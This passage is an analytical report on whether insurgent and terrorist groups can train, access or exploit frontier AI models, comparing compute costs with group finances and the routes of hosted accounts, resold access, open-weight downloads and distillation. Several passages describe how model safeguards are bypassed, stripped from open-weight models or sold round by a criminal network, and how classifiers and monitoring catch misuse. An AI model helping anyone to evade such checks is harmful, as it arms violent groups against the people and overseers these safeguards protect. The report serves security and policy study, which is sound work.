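# Can non-state armed groups acquire and exploit frontier AI, and does compute scale remain a barrier?

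## Armed groups, frontier AI and what is meant by compute

A non-state armed group is an organised group that uses force and is not part of a state, such as an insurgency, a terrorist organisation or an armed cartel. Such groups could not have built today's leading AI models, but they may be able to use them, because companies sell access for the price of a subscription and some developers release their models as free downloads. Security researchers disagree about how much military or criminal advantage this gives armed groups. Part of the disagreement is about compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. Large stocks of chips are expensive and hard to hide, so if an armed group needed a lot of compute to do harm with AI, states would find it easier to stop.

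### How far armed groups differ

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) surveys its field offices every year about the armed groups in their areas. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, put the number at more than 380. The ICRC reserves the term "non-state armed group" for the 130 or so that count in law as parties to an armed conflict, but the wider sense is more useful for AI because legal status does not affect who can download software. About a quarter of the 380 fully control some territory, and half collect taxes. Around nine in ten use infantry weapons and explosives, while only 12% use aerial weapons such as drones. These figures are working estimates from field staff, and the total fell from over 450 the year before largely because the ICRC refined its method and had less capacity on the ground.

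JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, is among the richer armed groups. The Jerusalem Post gives a UN figure of 7,000 to 8,000 fighters, half of them in Mali. From September 2025 the group blockaded fuel supplies to Mali's capital, Bamako, and destroyed hundreds of tankers. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) lists gold mining, road tolls, smuggling and kidnapping among JNIM's sources of income, with one reported ransom of about $50 million. The report relies heavily on what governments tell a team of UN experts. Lewis (2026), in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda’s Mali offensive, UN says*, described a later UN finding that the ransom helped to pay for the group's advances across West Africa. Most of the money went to the katibas, the local units that make up the JNIM coalition. A coalition that divides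 its money this way is poorly placed to spend $50 million on one technical project, and that sum is small compared with what leading companies spend on their best models.

Al-Shabaab, in Somalia, has a steadier income. It takes in over $100 million a year, according to a US Treasury figure reported in Garowe Online's *US targets Al-Shabaab fundraisers, money launderers with sanctions*. The UN Panel of Experts on Somalia found that checkpoints and the extortion of businesses bring in more than enough to fund the insurgency. With that surplus, the group can afford to try things that may not work.

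The Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), in the forests of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, have 600 to 700 fighters and get little money from outside, but they have satellite internet. According to the UN Security Council report, they use it to send propaganda in bulk to Islamic State's central media office and to convert cryptocurrency into mobile money in places without phone coverage. Living in a remote forest therefore no longer keeps a group offline. Neither use requires AI, but a connection good enough for both is also good enough to use a chatbot.

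An armed group's technical skill is harder to measure than its fighters or funds. Islamic State and al-Qaeda both appeal to cyber experts to join them, which suggests a shortage. A group that relies on a few members for a technical capability can lose it if they are arrested. Islamic State's Afghan branch reportedly lost control of around $100,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero when several people were arrested and nobody else could open their digital wallets.

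Size may also become a worse guide to what a group can do. A Brookings commentary on the next two decades of crime and militancy argues that AI, drones and synthetic drugs will reduce groups' need for land to tax and for thousands of people to work as fighters, lookouts, tax collectors and smugglers. This forecast rests on few measurements. The commentary acknowledges that some groups want land for its own sake, and the ICRC's survey shows that the old model is entrenched, since 81% of the groups that hold or contest territory have done so for four years or more.

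### Groups and lone attackers

A person who plans an attack alone is a different case, even if they claim to act for a group. The UN Security Council report found a persistent run of fairly unsophisticated plots in Europe and North America, most of them self-initiated or involving minimal contact with organisations abroad. The attacker at a Manchester synagogue in October 2025 phoned the authorities during the attack to claim it for Islamic State. It is unclear whether the attacker had any earlier tie to the group.

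Much of the public evidence on AI and violence concerns people like this, acting alone, and it applies poorly to organised groups. It can overstate or understate a group's uplift, which is researchers' term for how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. A novice with nobody to ask may get a good deal of uplift from AI tutoring, while an insurgency may get almost none because it already has people who know the subject. Islamic State's West African branch, for example, runs its own training camps, and in 2025 it sent about 100 specially trained fighters to each of two bases in north-eastern Nigeria. But a group also has the money and people to act on a good idea, and one member who learns to use a model well can use it on behalf of hundreds of others.

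The boundary between armed groups and individuals is also shifting. According to the United Nations account of a 2026 Security Council meeting, an official told the Council that Islamic State had become more dispersed and less able to direct operations from the centre, and that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI. Evidence about individuals becomes more relevant to an organisation as it relies more on sympathisers it has never met.

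### Frontier models, training and inference

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. General-purpose means that one model can translate a letter, write software and summarise a legal file, whereas a narrower system might only recognise faces. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities, so a group that acquires last year's best model gets the same capabilities that caused concern last year.

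A model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the one-off, expensive process that finds those numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word (a token). Software then measures the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones.

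Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a question one token at a time.

The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The compute available to a developer is the number of chips, times their speed, times the time they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running flat out for 100 days, would do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Real chips fall well short of their rated speed.)

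A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, and inference at about two. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens, round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy:

- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

By these figures, training the model takes as much computation as generating 30 billion answers. A group could have far too little compute to train such a model and still have plenty to run it.

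### Hosted and open-weight models

The way a developer releases a model determines who supplies the compute for inference. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and users reach it through an account. They need a phone or laptop, an internet connection and sometimes a means of payment. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can apply safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.

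An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. An armed group using one has to obtain the hardware, but no company sees its requests, and nobody can recall the model once it has been released. Many writers call these models open source, though strictly that term also covers the training code and data.

Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, from a 2024 series, identified control as the main difference between closed and open models. OpenAI could build refusals into ChatGPT because it kept the underlying model closed, though users repeatedly found ways round them. Anyone could adapt an open model such as GPT-J, and criminals may already have done so to make the fraud and hacking tools then sold on the dark web. Those tools were probably weaker than the leading models of the day, so the example suggests that criminals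 will modify models they can download, but not how good the results are.

The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new material. It typically takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for the original training, so a group that could never train a frontier model might still be able to adapt one.

A middle route is to rent machines from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. The group then needs no hardware of its own, but the cloud company may have to check who its customers are. This requirement is called a know-your-customer rule.

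### Three questions about compute

Before chatbots, it was reasonable to expect that AI would simply spread. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing harm*, argued that cheap commercial AI had lowered the barrier for terrorist, hacking and drug-trafficking groups. She contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which require a combination of money, natural resources and scientific expertise that only a wealthy and capable state has. AI came mostly from private firms and universities, some of it was open source, and in her view it didn't require as much capital or the same kind of specialist knowledge. Her examples were drones, cyberattacks and disinformation.

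Using AI has become at least as easy as Kreps expected. But building the most capable systems has become harder and now takes a great deal of capital and specialist skill, so in that respect the nuclear comparison looks closer than it did in 2021. A low price also doesn't guarantee that a technology reaches everyone. Kreps noted that Islamic State had flown $650 quadcopters over Mosul, yet years later the ICRC's 2025 survey found that only about one in eight armed groups had aerial weapons.

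The question of whether compute is a barrier therefore has three parts: whether an armed group can build a frontier model, whether it can use one that others have built, and whether it can use one on a large scale.

Compute is an obvious candidate for the main barrier to building a frontier model. The group would need thousands of advanced chips in one place, the electricity to run them, and engineers who can keep a training run going for weeks or months, and it would have to avoid air strikes throughout. Holding territory would be of limited help because a data centre is one of the easiest targets in a war zone to find and destroy.

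Compute looks like a much weaker barrier for ordinary use. If the model is hosted, the company hosting it provides the compute. To run an open-weight model, the group needs a machine with enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to answer in reasonable time. A laptop can be enough for a small model, but a very large one needs a rack of specialised chips.

Large-scale use is the least settled of the three. One propagandist who asks for twenty translations a day needs very little compute. Thousands of simultaneous conversations with potential recruits or fraud victims need far more, as does a fleet of agents, meaning models set up to carry out a task over many steps with software tools. The compute required grows with the number of copies and how long each one works. A group that rents compute has to pay for it and also becomes more visible, because a company can notice a large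 and odd pattern of use more easily than a single question. The Brookings forecast of crime without labour depends heavily on this kind of use, since it centres on a small number of people running automated scams against millions.

Existing policy ideas target different stages of AI development and use. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, so it regulates building models. In a commentary, Brookings explained that thresholds appeal to American and European policymakers because a model's risks are hard to know in advance and its size is a workable stand-in. It objected that a criminal tool such as FraudGPT would fall below any such threshold. Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies apply to whoever rents their machines, so they are mainly relevant to using AI at scale.

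### From access to execution

Even a group with all the compute it wants must gain access to a working model and adopt it before AI changes an attack. It can gain access through an account, a download, a purchase from criminals or theft. Adoption means making the model part of what the group does. This requires adoption capacity, which is the money, skills and organisation needed to turn an available technology into a working capability. Research on the Nigerian insurgency Boko Haram is most relevant to this step. A group can sometimes gain the skills faster by absorbing people who already have them. In August 2025 an established hacker group, Cyber Jihad Movement, pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda's de facto leader, which could add to al-Qaeda's cyber capabilities, according to the UN Security Council report.

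The same report found that terrorist organisations had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda, but that this was not a "step change" in capability. The finding is based on information up to mid-December 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Planning is the stage at which a model advises a group by gathering information, comparing options or explaining something the group did not understand. Execution is the attack itself. Much can go wrong between the two, either because the group lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and not from written instructions, or because it lacks resources such as troops. Governments told the UN's experts that JNIM was unlikely to overrun Bamako soon because it lacked the capacity to occupy the city, and a better plan would not have supplied the missing troops. The gap between planning and execution is narrower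 in a cyberattack because the model can carry out some of the steps itself, so the amount of compute a group can pay for may start to matter again.

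## Why armed groups cannot train a frontier model, and how fast the cost falls

An armed group's lack of compute matters most in training. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most developers now keep their training compute secret, so larger runs have probably taken place. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

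### What a frontier training run takes

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For a common Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

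On those assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 167,000 chips working together. At 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be $2.8 billion. A company that owns its chips pays less because it doesn't cover a cloud provider's profit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, which spread the price of hardware over its working life and add energy. The most expensive run in that chart costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

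If Al-Shabaab spent its entire income of just over $100 million a year on renting compute, it would need almost eight years to pay for that one run. The $50 million ransom that helped fund JNIM's advances would cover about 6% of the cost.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the bill. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The final runs' share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. If a group had to spend in similar proportions, its $800 million run would be part of a bill of roughly $3.5 billion to $8 billion. A group that copied proven methods would need fewer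 experiments, but Denain and Wu had data on only three companies and couldn't tell how much money this would save.

MiniMax is the best argument that cost alone doesn't rule out an armed group building a model. It spent $141 million on research compute in a year, not far above Al-Shabaab's annual income. MiniMax isn't at the frontier, but it trains and sells general-purpose models. It depends on cloud companies for all of its research compute. Unlike Al-Shabaab, it has suppliers that will keep renting to it, and it can recruit engineers openly.

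The leading companies spend far more. Compute cost Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. That is more than $100 million a day, about as much as Al-Shabaab raises in a year. Much of the money pays for answering customers' requests, so the comparison exaggerates what it costs to build a model. Big developers also reserve capacity years ahead, through contracts that no supplier would knowingly sign with an armed group. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay for about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

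Chips on this scale need a site and a power supply. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, and says it costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Some of the paper's cost figures come from consultancies and vendors, but Epoch AI's are of the same order per megawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even very large companies struggle to keep up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

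Woodward and Rogoyski examined whether small and middle-sized states could train their own frontier models, and concluded that no state besides the United States and China is credibly on the way to doing so independently. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and still relies on American chips. Expertise is another obstacle, since research staff make up a quarter to half of development costs and a newcomer can't simply buy the know-how that leading laboratories have accumulated. If governments with national budgets, open borders and legal access to chips can't train a frontier model independently, an armed group has no realistic chance.

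### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

All of these figures are for the newest models. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls every year, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

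A simple formula describes the fall:

C(t) = C₀ / (h × a)ᵗ

C₀ is the cost of reaching some level of capability today, and C(t) is the cost of reaching the same level t years from now. The letter h stands for the yearly gain in computation per dollar, and a for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If h is 1.5 and a is 2, the cost falls threefold each year. To find when a budget B will be enough, set C(t) equal to B and solve for t:

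t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(h × a)

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and a group has $1 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the group can afford it. That takes about 3.3 years (ln 100 / ln 4) if the cost falls fourfold a year, or about 6.6 years if it halves each year.

Published estimates give some idea of which rate is more likely. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips' computation per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes *h* about 1.41. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a study which found that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, which makes *a* about 2.7. The study's margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 13 months. The table applies these rates to the same illustrative fall from $100 million to $1 million.

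| Gains that reach the group | Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only (a = 1) | 1.4-fold | 13.3 |
| Better chips, modest algorithmic gains (a = 1.41) | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| Better chips, slow end of the estimate (a = 1.9) | 2.7-fold | 4.7 |
| Better chips, central estimate (a = 2.7) | 3.8-fold | 3.4 |
| Better chips, fast end of the estimate (a = 4.8) | 6.8-fold | 2.4 |

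If the cost falls fourfold each year, a group with ten times as much money reaches a given level only about 20 months sooner. The rate of decline matters much more than the group's budget, and most of the uncertainty about that rate comes from *a*.

By the same arithmetic, the cost of the $800 million run would have to fall eightyfold to reach $10 million, a tenth of Al-Shabaab's annual income. That would take a little over three years if the cost falls fourfold each year, and a little over six if it halves each year. These estimates cover only the final run, not the experiments, the staff or somewhere to house the chips. They also assume that the price of computation falls. A group pays the market rate, and Epoch notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a shortage could keep rental prices high even as the chips improve.

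Kembery quotes a well-known 2024 projection by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that at current trends the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold within five years. That is almost exactly fourfold a year, close to the central estimate in the table. Kembery inferred that in 2029 matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car, and a small model such as Microsoft's Phi-3 would cost about $83.

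The projection still has more than two years to run, and the evidence so far is imprecise. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions to train. If that means a fall from $50 million to $5 million, the cost has dropped a little more than twofold a year, and a thousandfold fall would take nine years. If it means a fall from $90 million to $1 million, the cost has dropped slightly faster than Scharre projected. An earlier case fits the projection better. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Scharre looks right that costs will keep falling, but his projected rate looks somewhat too fast as a guide to what an outsider would pay.

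### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Falling costs help everyone who trains models, including the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more people and organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so a company that spends a billion dollars gets a better model than the same money would have bought before.

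They work through a case with three kinds of developer: a large one, a medium one and an individual with little money. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability, "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to, then the medium one, and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has moved on to capabilities that the others can't reach.

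Their basic model holds everyone's spending constant, but in reality the leaders spend more each year. Poleg's chart shows the cost of the most expensive run growing about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubling every year. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each year's best model costs twice as much to train as the last and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fourfold a year. A group with a constant budget has to wait six months longer for each year's best model than for the previous year's. The group can afford better models over time, but it falls further behind the leaders.

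Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, extended this trend to 2030, when a frontier run might use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Almost no company could afford that, let alone an insurgency. Belfield also named developments that would weaken the argument, including big algorithmic improvements and better ways of spreading a training run across many sites. Spreading out the training would matter a good deal to an armed group, because it would no longer need one large site that would be an obvious target.

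How much the leaders' advantage helps defenders depends on what a group wants to do. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds almost nothing. A group that wants to translate propaganda loses nothing by using a model that is years old if it already translates well. In a direct contest, such as one between a hacker's model and a defender's, having the weaker model can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues therefore see the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others as a chance to prepare, for example by using the stronger model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a much better model may not produce a defence.

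They also note that some specialised scientific models are an exception to the rule that dangerous capabilities start with the largest developers, because these models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. High training costs keep armed groups from building frontier models but do little to stop anyone from building a narrow one, for which skill and data are the bigger obstacles.

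### Whether small developers get the same efficiency gains

The formula uses one value of a for everybody. This is probably its weakest assumption.

One problem is secrecy. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues observed that advances increasingly stayed inside the leading companies and got out through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who changed jobs. Denain and Wu add that followers can learn from publications, rumours, studying a finished model, or just knowing that something is possible. An armed group can read papers, but it is unlikely to hire a senior engineer from OpenAI, so it gets new methods late.

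Some efficiency gains may also be large only for developers who already have a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by rerunning the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small experiments. These innovations explained only a small part of the efficiency gain that earlier research had estimated. Most of the gain they could account for came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with compute. They concluded that algorithmic progress for small models had been much slower than assumed.

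If this finding is right, the table's central estimate has costs falling too fast for an armed group. As a capability gets cheaper, the training run it needs gets smaller, and algorithmic gains are weaker for small runs. A better guess would then be that the cost halves each year rather than falling fourfold, so a fall from $100 million to $1 million would take closer to seven years than three. But the finding is about past gains, and the transformer is already public. Future gains could come from methods that work just as well on a small budget, such as better training data.

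Recent data from OpenAI raise the opposite possibility, that a has gone up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. The error, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

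That doesn't measure *a*, because a company can also lower its loss by spending more compute. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with the extra compute it had built up. The timing fits, but the argument relies partly on guesses about which model is which. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss figures also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Even if OpenAI has become much more efficient, an armed group benefits only once the methods become known outside the company.

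### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is cheaper than training a model from scratch. The developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. The student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text because it learns from the answers of a model already trained on such text.

Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5. Kembery reports that the models matched or beat others about twice their size on standard tests. Those tests resemble the textbook-style questions, so the scores may overstate the models' ability.

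Developers also distill models without the owner's permission. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The evidence about Z.ai is weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu put little weight on that because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

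The student's extra training can take very little compute. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing model with 100 billion parameters on 13 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, or 13 billion tokens in all. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.13% of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. At the rental price and utilisation used above for Grok 4, it would cost about $12,500, which many armed groups could pay. The teacher's answers are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance may be falling tenfold to a thousandfold a year.

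A group that wants to distill a model is therefore held back by access and expertise rather than by money and chips. It needs access to a strong teacher, and millions of requests are hard to hide from the company that runs the teacher. It needs people who can choose useful questions, discard bad answers and tell whether the student has improved or only sounds more like its teacher. The student also can't learn from answers the teacher refused to give. MiniMax had a large supply of Claude's answers and a professional staff, and it still spent $141 million on research compute in a year.

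The $12,500 also excludes the cost of training the student, a model with 100 billion parameters that someone else has already paid to train. A group that trained its own student from scratch would have to pay for most of a full training run. If a group starts from an open-weight model instead, most of its capability comes from the download, and distillation can only add to that.

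## How a group can obtain a model that others have built

An armed group that can't train a frontier model has four ways to get one. It can open an account with the company that runs the model, buy access from criminals, download an open-weight model, or steal weights that a developer has kept private. Cost is a serious obstacle only to theft. The other three differ less in cost than in how good the model is, who can cut the group off, and what record the group leaves.

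### An ordinary account

Signing up is the easiest way to use one of the best models available. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, lists developer prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received. At those prices, translating twenty 1,000-token texts a day would cost a propagandist about $29 a month. The model also comes with ordinary subscriptions.

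The user needs little beyond the ability to write a clear question. A satellite link like the ADF's is fast enough, but the group can't get answers when the link is down, which is a drawback where governments shut down the internet or armies jam signals.

A group with an account gets a current frontier model with some abilities blocked. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version for vetted organisations that has fewer safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the two share one underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. If they flag a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic accepts that any model's safeguards can probably be bypassed. For translation, general research or ordinary programming, the group gets much the same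 help as any other customer.

The company can close an account at any time, and it has plenty of evidence for deciding when to do so, including the account details, the payment and the requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

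Woodward and Rogoyski recount the best-documented abuse of a hosted model, in which a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic's monitoring caught this large and unusual operation in September 2025, but only after the hackers had broken into a small number of their targets. A cell that asked for a few translations a week would give the company far less to notice.

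### Access from criminals

A group that doesn't want an account in its own name, or has lost one, may be able to buy access from someone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper because attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets one program send requests to another, in this case to a hosted model.

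An earlier case partly shows how resale works. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected customers' exposed login credentials and used them to get into AI services. They sold that access to others, with instructions for producing material the services were meant to refuse, much of it sexual imagery of celebrities. Microsoft sued, seized a website the network relied on, and publicly named four of the people it held responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

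The NCSC gave no prices, but resold access probably costs less than an account, because a thief who isn't paying the bill can undercut the company. The buyer needs about the same skills and internet connection as an ordinary customer, plus a criminal contact. In principle the model is the same, but a dishonest seller could pass off a cheap open-weight model as an expensive hosted one, and a buyer with little experience of either might not notice.

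Resold access is also unreliable. It ends when the real account holder questions a bill, the company spots the misuse, or the seller disappears. The company still receives every request, but under a stranger's name, which makes the requests harder to connect to the group. But the seller knows something about the buyer, and police can arrest the seller and seize the records.

The NCSC was describing cyberattackers in general, and none of this shows that insurgents or terrorist organisations are buying access. In an earlier assessment, covering the period to 2027, it judged that most cyber threat groups outside the most capable states were almost certain to concentrate on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models. That fits what attackers were doing by November, and an armed group that wanted to hack would have the same reasons to use such models.

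### Downloading an open-weight model

Open-weight models are free to download, but the group needs hardware and someone who can install and maintain the software. That is ordinary IT work for a small model and considerably harder for a very large one.

The group needs a good internet connection only once, to download the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model is 2.8 terabytes, and downloading it at 100 megabits a second would take about two and a half days. A model with 8 billion parameters would take about 11 minutes. Someone in a city could download either one, copy it to a drive and carry the drive to a camp with no internet.

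The website that supplied the model file may keep a record of the download, but the developer cannot see what the group does with the model afterwards. If the group rents cloud machines to run it, the cloud company has a customer record and can end the contract, but the group can take its copy elsewhere.

A company can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because every copy is complete. Copies on other people's drives will keep working even if the developer deletes the original, changes the licence or asks websites to take the model down. Releasing a safer version doesn't replace them either. A court could punish somebody for keeping a copy, but the authorities would have to find it first.

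People can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards once it is released, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests circulate openly online, so a group doesn't have to make its own. It would still need some skill to choose between them, since the alterations can make a model less accurate.

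Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition and restricted in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. The comparison holds for models that are already released but not for future ones, because a frontier model is expensive and only a few companies can make one. China couldn't take back Kimi K3, but it could stop its developers from releasing the next generation, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

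### How far behind open-weight models are

A group that downloads a model usually gets a weaker one than it could use through an account. Researchers generally express the difference as a lag, counting back from the best open-weight model to the first closed model that scored as well.

Open-weight models now trail the closed frontier by three to four months in general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. The average gap in score was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

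The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a similar figure in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Open-weight models also do worse than their general scores suggest outside hacking. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

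A model that is a few months behind the leading ones can be much less capable. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI. Woodward and Rogoyski set out the results. In one test, models had to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker likes, while the most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models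 finished it six or seven times.

Those results overstate how useful the closed models would be to an attacker, because the testers had switched off the companies' outer layer of safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An attacker with an ordinary account would have faced those safeguards, so the practical gap between a downloaded model and a hosted one may be smaller than the gap in scores.

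AISI published its latest results on 8 December, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, so an ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations was available to anyone about five months later. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, while the cyber capability available to everyone had increased.

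A five-month wait is short for an insurgency that has been fighting for a decade. But all these figures describe the best open-weight models, which are also among the largest. A group with one good desktop computer has to use a much smaller model, so its lag will be longer than any of these figures.

### Models withheld from general release

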